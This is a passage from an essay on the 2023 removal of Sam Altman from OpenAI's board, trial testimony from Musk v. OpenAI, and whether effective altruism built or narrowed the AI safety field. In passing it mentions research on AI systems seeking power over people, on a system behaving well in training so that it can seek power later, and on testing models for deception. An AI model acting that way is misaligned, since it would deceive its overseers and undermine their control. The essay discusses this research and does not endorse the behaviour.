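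The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November, and by Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into what had happened. A week later, Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

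### The directors' explanation and the official review

The board had given no example of Altman's lack of candour, so outsiders speculated about why it had removed him, and one theory involved a secret technical breakthrough. Shear, who had taken the job knowing little more than the public did, denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the cause. Toner first commented publicly on 29 November, writing on X that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

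Toner gave details on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and provided screenshots. Fortune (2024) wrote that her account might have been dismissed as sour grapes if others had not just made damaging accusations too. One was Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who had left OpenAI that month and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities, so it does not corroborate Toner's claims about Altman's honesty.

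By then the new board had completed its own review. In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers had hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, in March 2024.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for removing Altman. The cause was "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the directors and Altman, not concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. The lawyers criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their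 broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the turmoil (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

On its face, the summary contradicts the theory that directors fired Altman to slow down AI, but it may not be reliable. The people who supervised the review had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in telling customers that nobody had found its products unsafe. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the review to judge it. Zilis, by then a former director, told the court she was concerned that the public had not learned what really happened. Still, I would have expected a whitewash to criticize the directors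 more. The summary supports them on the main point, which was awkward for a company that had just reappointed the man they removed.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

The testimony comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused them of betraying its nonprofit mission. His lawyers used the removal as evidence to attack Altman's credibility, and OpenAI's lawyers questioned the directors' competence and loyalties. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

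On 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. It found that he had missed the three-year deadline for bringing them, and did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) or whether Microsoft had aided a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, and Musk vowed to appeal. Nobody had asked the jury whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, so the sworn evidence is more useful on that question than the verdict.

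Toner testified in a deposition that the process started when Sutskever contacted her and expressed serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She also said that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that the launch did not surprise her much because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026).

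McCauley gave similar evidence. She said that people inside the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, producing "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". She also connected the problem to AI safety. Doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, at a time when she thought the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

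Sutskever's role was larger than his 2023 apology had suggested. He told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He a produced a 52-page memo, which began by claiming that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition, he said that the independent directors had asked him for the memo, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in an email that disappears after it is read. Sutskever believed that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to stop them.

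Murati, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots, said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, was at times deceptive with her and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had nevertheless wanted him back in November 2023, because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and she did not trust the process the directors had used to fire him. She testified that after his return he continued to avoid controversial decisions and tell people what they wanted to hear.

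Altman testified near the end of the trial. Much of his testimony was about Musk, who he said had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. Sutskever took a good deal of his case from Murati, and the independent directors took much of theirs from Sutskever. Under questioning by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, Sutskever conceded that he had not checked several of the stories. He had written that Altman lost his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had named people the directors might want to interview,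 but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Some of the complaints did not depend on Murati. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and Zilis, who was on the board at the time of the launch, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about it. Zilis was close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but she had also sent Altman a sympathetic message after his removal. The complaint about the startup fund also concerned Altman's direct dealings with the board. In their account of the testimony, Field and Lopatto give his lack of candour about the fund as the main reason for the removal, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's statement that there was no single cause.

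### The four directors' ties to effective altruism

Toner had the closest ties. Before joining CSET, she had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had helped launch CSET with a $55 million grant. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, had sat on OpenAI's board before her. In Sutskever's deposition, Eddy traced these links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, to the Amodeis. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy.

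McCauley had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The role gave her responsibility within the movement, which is a stronger tie than a grant would be.

D'Angelo's best-known link to effective altruism is through the donor Moskovitz. He was an early executive at Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, and later sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. These business ties are weak evidence of what he believes, and he is not publicly known for any role in an effective altruist organisation. He was the only one of the four to keep his seat in the deal with Altman, and he is still a director.

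Sutskever is not publicly known to have had any such role either, though he worried about the dangers of advanced AI and left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. When Eddy asked him about Toner's criticism of OpenAI in an academic paper, his answers suggested that he thought she had behaved badly.

Two of the four board members who voted to remove the chief executive had documented ties to effective altruism. The other two held no known post in the movement, and one of them began the discussions about removing him.

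### Whether the movement's ideas caused the removal

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among OpenAI's first outside investors, wrote in The Information during the crisis that the directors had misapplied effective altruism, which he called their religion, and could have set back the benefits of AI. The Wall Street Journal also linked the crisis to effective altruism that week. This was a natural guess at the time, since the board had given almost no explanation and Bankman-Fried, convicted two weeks earlier, had already damaged the movement's reputation.

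A good case can be made for this view without alleging a plot. If two directors believe, as many longtermists do, that advanced AI could end human history and that their board may be one of the few bodies able to prevent it, they will take evasiveness by the chief executive far more seriously than an ordinary director would. They will act sooner on incomplete evidence, because waiting could be disastrous, and worry less about the financial damage. They may also view favorably a rival company whose founders share their concerns. Several events before and after the vote fit this description.

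One dispute was over a paper by Toner. In October 2023 she and two colleagues at CSET, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies signal their intentions for AI. They wrote that the release of ChatGPT had created a sense of urgency among competitors, leading them to speed up or "circumvent internal safety and ethics review processes". Sutskever recalled that the paper praised Anthropic, and he called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish. He talked to Altman about having her leave the board and at one point supported the idea.

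People who blame effective altruism can see in the paper a director loyal to a movement and a rival company, but the directors' complaint was about what Altman did next. According to the testimony, he told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that director denied saying so. An unsigned online article, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, identifies her as McCauley. If the testimony is right, Altman misled Sutskever about what another director had said in order to get Toner off the board, which would alarm any board, whatever its members thought about AI.

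The dates also suggest that the paper was not the main cause. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, since well before the paper came out. A few weeks after discussing Toner's removal, he voted with her to remove Altman.

After the vote, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In Sutskever's recollection, Toner answered, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. To employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company, this must have sounded fanatical. Yet Toner's answer follows closely from OpenAI's own documents. Investors had signed agreements stating that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so, and the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. A lawyer with no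 opinion about AI could have reached the same conclusion. Aprill and her co-authors, who specialise in nonprofit law, think that if the directors were checking whether Altman was advancing the charitable purposes, they were "acting responsibly".

But the documents only made it permissible to let OpenAI fail, not wise. Sutskever owed the same duty as Toner and could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but his answer for November 2023 was "definitely 'No'". They were working from the same mission but disagreed about how bad things were. This difference in beliefs probably did matter, although it concerned whether to reverse the removal after the vote had taken place.

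The Anthropic talks also fit both accounts. Merging with a company run by Karnofsky's wife and her brother looks suspicious to anyone who already suspects the directors of serving a movement. But the board had lost its chief executive and was about to lose its staff, so it needed someone who could run a leading AI company, and there were very few candidates. Dario Amodei had worked at OpenAI and knew it well. Sutskever dated the proposal to one or two days after the removal. He had heard speculation about Anthropic contacting directors but seems to have known nothing definitive.

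WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not motivated the decision, but some of the alleged lies were about safety procedures. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed new models. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had never asked Kwon and did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. The unsigned article also lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the board's concerns. Any director who cared about good management would object to being misled about such things, and a fear of human extinction would strengthen that objection. The New York Times reported at the time that some directors thought Altman too focused on expansion at the expense of safety, and McCauley's remark about rising stakes suggests a similar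 concern. The directors' worry about AI was probably one reason his candour mattered so much to them, which is compatible with his candour being the real issue.

The board's conduct also has two possible explanations. Toner acknowledged that the directors did not hear from Altman or Brockman, look at their personnel files, or consult Microsoft, investors or customers. They may have acted hastily because they believed that a great deal was at stake. Sutskever gave a different explanation, that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. The secrecy was at least partly his doing, since he feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he found out. He had also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to "feel strongly either way".

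The evidence suggests that the removal did not originate with effective altruism. Sutskever started it, D'Angelo probably asked for the evidence against the chief executive, and Murati provided most of it. None of the three is known to have held a post in the movement. Their complaints were that the chief executive misled colleagues and set them against each other, which could have come up at a company that had nothing to do with AI.

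But Sutskever needed all three independent directors, and two of them, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. Other people in those two seats would have seen the same memo and screenshots. They might still have voted to dismiss Altman, or they might have hired a law firm, warned him and waited, which was a reasonable course if WilmerHale was right that his conduct did not require removal. The testimony does not show which they would have chosen, because none of the lawyers' questions could test it. Toner and McCauley's beliefs could have changed the outcome only by making them readier to act than other directors would have been.

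## The case that effective altruism built the field

About a week after Altman returned to OpenAI, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that the public knew effective altruism only for Bankman-Fried and the boardroom fight. He responded in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Alexander, 2023) with a long list of the movement's achievements, the longest part of which concerned AI. He credited effective altruists with founding the field of AI safety and raising it "from nothing" to the point where eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were urging policymakers to take it seriously. Coefficient Giving makes the more modest claim that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

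Both claims rest on the argument that effective altruist donors paid for AI safety work while it still looked eccentric. People had warned about advanced AI since the 1960s, yet governments, universities and companies spent almost nothing on preparing for it. Because of the donors' early funding, when ChatGPT made the subject urgent, companies could hire safety researchers with years of practice, and governments setting up AI institutes could find people who already understood the risks. If the donors had also waited until the danger was obvious, those people would have been starting from scratch in 2023.

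### From small grants to jobs

Open Philanthropy's early AI grants felt highly speculative to the people making them. Coefficient Giving recalls that there were few people to fund and no clear idea of which research would help, so it spent mainly on training and on young research centres, and let them try different approaches. It also paid for recruitment. In 2017, for example, it gave 80,000 Hours $1,125,000 to hire staff, raise salaries and advertise its free career advice (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

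Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's field-building team, explains the reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). A researcher who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life almost doubles their own contribution. This "multiplier effect" depends on courses, conferences and conversations changing people's careers, which Bergal thinks they often do. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

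Coefficient Giving's favourite example is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to it, $250,000, in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). The fellows spend twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or working remotely, and receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

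According to MATS, about 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field. One is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, began research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and joined MATS in early 2023. He worked out a research plan and met his first colleagues there, and says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Philanthropists in AI safety supplied Apollo's starting capital.

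Many other alumni took jobs with existing employers. MATS counts more than 200 at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the think tank RAND. Coefficient Giving, however, believes that many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a programme to find and fund ambitious founders.

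The field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, to about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them technical. These are rough estimates of the staff of known safety organisations. They include some people at broader institutes who mostly study other things, but they leave out many academics and company researchers who do similar work under another name, so the true number is probably higher. The fellowships alone may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the field a year earlier, though nobody knows how many will find jobs in it.

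### Open Philanthropy's own research

Open Philanthropy also employed its own researchers to work out how much AI mattered. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined full-time in 2019 and eventually led the team, describes its work in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). An early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

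The first of these was about timing. Ajeya Cotra used the human brain and other "biological anchors" to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain itself performs. Tom Davidson asked what one should expect if one knew little more than how long people had been trying to build such a system. On "fast", Davidson modelled how quickly AI might go from matching people at some work to far surpassing them. On "big", he and David Roodman examined whether AI could make the world economy grow explosively. In his reports on "bad", Carlsmith examined whether AI systems might seek power over people, and whether a system might behave well in training so that it could seek power later.

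The reports were meant to examine the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, above all the belief that the stakes of work on AI were very high. The team wanted thoughtful readers who did not trust the foundation's staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point to the mistake. They modeled the reports on GiveWell's published analyses of malaria nets. Carlsmith admits that they expected few people to read the reports so closely.

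This research is a real part of the case, because other funders had little reason to pay for years of work on questions that crossed so many disciplines. But Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority in 2016, before the team existed, so the team's reports could refine or challenge that decision but were not the reason for it. Turning them into grants was also hard. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes that a good theoretical paper is a long way from a funding plan. He long doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and says the rapid progress of AI changed his mind. Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson left in 2025. Carlsmith went to Anthropic, despite sharing the worry that it already employs too much of the field's talent.

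### What researchers say brought them in

The most direct evidence comes from two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people what had shaped their careers. In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of the 329 respondents said that one of their four most important influences was a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The question was open-ended, so people could also name a partner or their own curiosity. The table gives some of their answers.

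| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and its local versions | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

The figure for MATS is low partly because the survey mostly captured what had influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when the fellowship was new and small. Bergal says that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, while newcomers now often encounter the subject directly.

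The 2020 survey covered people working on, or interested in, longtermist causes in general. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that he ran it with Claire Zabel, who led the foundation's grantmaking in that area. Respondents listed what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Open Philanthropy judged that 45 to 50 per cent of the 867 items listed clearly came from effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The rest included supportive families and a naturally open mind.

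Individual stories make these figures easier to believe. Neel Nanda, who now leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he was pretty sure he would go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". He got to know effective altruists at Cambridge, and a call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working on AI safety. He nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but took three safety internships instead.

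Bergal picked the stories, though, and the surveys have a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy chose the 2020 respondents because it expected them to do a lot of good, and it could see who had written what. It found some of the 2023 respondents through organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. As Bergal acknowledges, respondents may also have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because they knew who was asking. Neither survey was designed to follow people who joined a university group and then went into finance anyway, so the answers cannot show how often such a group changes a career.

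They also provide little information about researchers outside the movement's network. An automated count of papers at the three main machine learning conferences found nine on AI safety in 2019, five of which had a traceable link to a safety organisation, company safety team or funder. For 2026, with one of the conferences still to come, the count was 999. Only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in full had such a link. The check misses some connections, but most people now publishing on AI safety probably did not come through the programmes that Bergal describes.

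### Whether the field would have grown anyway

The figures for MATS have the same problem as the surveys. Coefficient Giving funds MATS and takes the 80 per cent figure from it, and Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied (46 per cent of those eligible), 78 per cent were doing alignment research, many of them without an employer. The true share could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment research, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

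A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that they were disproportionately successful alumni and advises treating their answers as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

Even with an accurate figure, we would not know how many alumni would have entered the field without MATS. Hobbhahn had been preparing for safety work for years before he applied. About a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so rejection evidently does not stop everyone from trying again. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

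Companies were also building up their safety teams in these years. When alumni in the 2025 survey explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills and 30 a stronger résumé. Better skills add to the field, but a stronger résumé may only affect who gets a job that the company would have filled anyway.

A fair test would compare fellows with people who almost became fellows. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* does this for a Dutch Research Council grant, using the council's rankings to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who were nearly as good. MATS could do something similar, since its mentors rank applicants and it put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. Following both groups for a few years would show whether the fellowship changes careers or mostly selects people who would have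 succeeded anyway. But the comparison could understate what the program's donors achieve together, because applicants MATS turned away might join another fellowship with the same donors.

No such comparison is possible for the field as a whole, so one has to judge what other people would have done with the same problem. Alexander's way of assigning credit does not help much with this. He counts an achievement if effective altruists paid for it or did the work, and so credits them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. At least two of the original paper's six authors identified as effective altruists, including the lead author, Paul Christiano. But they were part of OpenAI's safety team, and OpenAI might have developed the method without them. Alexander halves his total for hens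 freed from cages because some of the organisations involved had no ties to the movement, but he makes no such deduction for AI.

Alexander also admits to "slightly conflating" effective altruism with the rationalist community around LessWrong and with worry about AI in general. The worry about AI is older than the movement, and more respondents in 2023 named Yudkowsky's writing than MacAskill's. Musk, not Open Philanthropy, paid for most of the field's first big grant programme in 2015. The claim that effective altruism "founded the field" is therefore too strong. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Alexander's essay, a reader called elifland raised the broader objection that a list of good things the movement has done cannot show that it has been good for the world overall.

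Defenders can answer that the decades before 2015 are evidence of what happens without such donors, since anyone with money could have acted on the early warnings and hardly anyone did. A sceptic may reply that there was little to study until AI systems became capable, and that interest would have followed once they did. This is partly right, but the interest came late. AI was advancing quickly by 2019, yet only nine of the 2,701 papers accepted by the three conferences that year were about safety. In 2022 safety papers were still 1 per cent of the total. The share passed 4 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2026, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore.

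Universities might have been slow to catch up even then. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Companies had the chips and would surely have done some safety research to make their products reliable, but they had less reason to study dangers that their products did not yet pose.

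Without effective altruism, AI safety would most likely still exist today but would have started several years later. ChatGPT would have drawn in many of the researchers who now publish on AI safety, and companies would have hired safety staff. But they would have had far fewer experienced people to hire in 2023, and organisations such as Apollo might have come later or not at all. The movement has its strongest claim to credit for the field's growth from roughly 2015 to 2022, when little other money was available, and a much weaker claim for the growth since then.

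## The case that it narrowed the field

Many critics accept that effective altruists built up AI safety but object to what they built. Most of these critics are sociologists of science or researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes. AI ethics grew out of studies of systems in use, as Silva and Oduro explain in *Whose Safety?* (2026). One such study found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. The critics argue that the movement's money and institutions led people to equate AI risk with a future system escaping human control or helping someone kill millions, which drew attention away from the people AI is hurting now.

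### What the word "safety" leaves out

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think most safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, and an influential 2016 research agenda for the field used the broad phrase "unintended and harmful behavior". But they argue that people in the field use the word "safety" more narrowly in practice, talking mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause or treating safety as a branch of engineering. Research on biased algorithms, misinformation, privacy or the use of artists' work without consent fits the broader definition, but people in the field often treat it as marginal or as outside AI safety.

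Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and they want researchers on both kinds of harm to take part when politicians discuss AI safety.

The narrow meaning also appears in the safety policies of frontier AI companies, which list the capabilities a new model would need to have before the company adds safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could work much worse for Black users without triggering new safeguards. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, at Nvidia and Cohere.

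Effective altruists, at least, left such harms out deliberately. Karnofsky had ranked job losses and inequality lower partly because they were less neglected. It is reasonable for one foundation to favour neglected problems, but it causes trouble when that foundation's shortlist defines "AI safety", because a minister who asks for a briefing on the subject will then hear only about the problems on the list. The plain definition also has a drawback, since it would put specialists in copyright and in engineered pandemics in one field, though they share few methods.

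### How the community passes on its ideas

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton University studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The descriptive study traces the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and examines four places where the community develops and spreads them.

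The first is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. In its 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy found many real people with similar histories, and its staff counted them as successes.

The other three are forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Forecasts such as Cotra's provide dates and probabilities that others can cite. Research papers turn the worry into technical problems. In prize competitions, donors pay for the best answers to questions they have chosen. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. According to a summary of their argument by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, the community's members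 are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that they keep influencing the global debate.

The description is recognisable, but much of it would fit any young academic field. Physicists also recruit students, award prizes and read one another's papers. The study excluded AI ethics and other neighbouring communities by design, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than they are.

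Ahmed made a more specific complaint in a podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). She said the FTX Future Fund had paid some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research, and that they treated the money as an ordinary grant without asking what project it served. She and some colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. She contrasted this with research funded by the tobacco industry, where authors must disclose their funding, and said similar disclosure here would show how some voices were crowding out others. These are anecdotes, and she gave no figures for how often such things happened, but disclosure would be easy to adopt and would help settle the argument.

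### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of AGI

The same issue of First Monday carried the best-known attack on the movement's ideas. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, wrote it with Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on AI safety and spent ten years among the people the article criticises. They asked why companies are trying to build AGI. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half of the answer, and that the rest is a set of overlapping ideologies, which the article calls the "TESCREAL bundle".

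TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and the people building AGI use the language of safety to "evade accountability".

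Several steps in the argument are historical claims that documents can support or refute. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists them: twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, the other six ideologies are closely connected to it, and the same people often belong to several of these communities. Torres adds that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had long been involved in these circles and started the company because they expected AGI to be a turning point in history.

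The claim about money is also historical, but it needs qualifying. Gebru and Torres name eight current and former billionaires, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who together put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. Charitable grants for AI safety came to well under $1 billion even in 2025, so most of that money must have gone elsewhere.

Torres also believes that without these ideologies we "almost certainly" would not be talking about AGI. This guess is doubtful, because Good wrote about superhuman machines decades before effective altruism existed, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a warning about the dominance of machines from a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

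Other steps are guilt by association. Even if eugenicists invented transhumanism, someone who now wants to make AI safe need not share their contempt for other people. Gebru and Torres do offer more recent evidence, quoting offensive statements by leading figures and pointing to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. These statements count against the people who made them. But the article also calls such attitudes "pervasive" in the community, which quotations from a few prominent members cannot establish.

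Grouping seven movements together causes a similar problem. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label draws attention to assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that AI will largely determine the future. But the bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres partly concedes this, telling Hendrix that many people at AI companies reject these visions or do not know how close they are to them.

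*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related accusation from people in AI ethics, that elites worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. This may be true of some donors, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will prioritize that threat, whatever their philosophy.

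The most persuasive argument in Gebru and Torres's article is about testing and does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers normally test a product for the uses it was designed for. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design tests that establish what it is safe for. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a definite purpose instead. Safety researchers can reply that they test general models for particular dangers, as Apollo does for deception, but such tests find only the problems someone thought to look for.

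### Measuring the split between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the set.

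They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 per cent could be linked through a chain of at most five collaborations, against 21.5 per cent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same authors. The separation is therefore real, though moderate by this measure.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the two fields depend on a few go-betweens, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of co-authorship networks and little from the split between the fields. In addition, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. A single keyword could be enough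 to match, but the overlap suggests that many researchers have at least touched on both subjects.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups worried about opaque models, weak governance and results that others could not reproduce. Part of the contrast comes from the sampling, because the ethics papers came from two ethics conferences and many of the safety papers came from a list of safety organisations and researchers.

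Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they usually classed work on social bias in language models as ethics, which accounts for some of this gap. But of the 254 papers focused on race, whichever field they were in, only three described racial harm as a safety problem in their abstracts.

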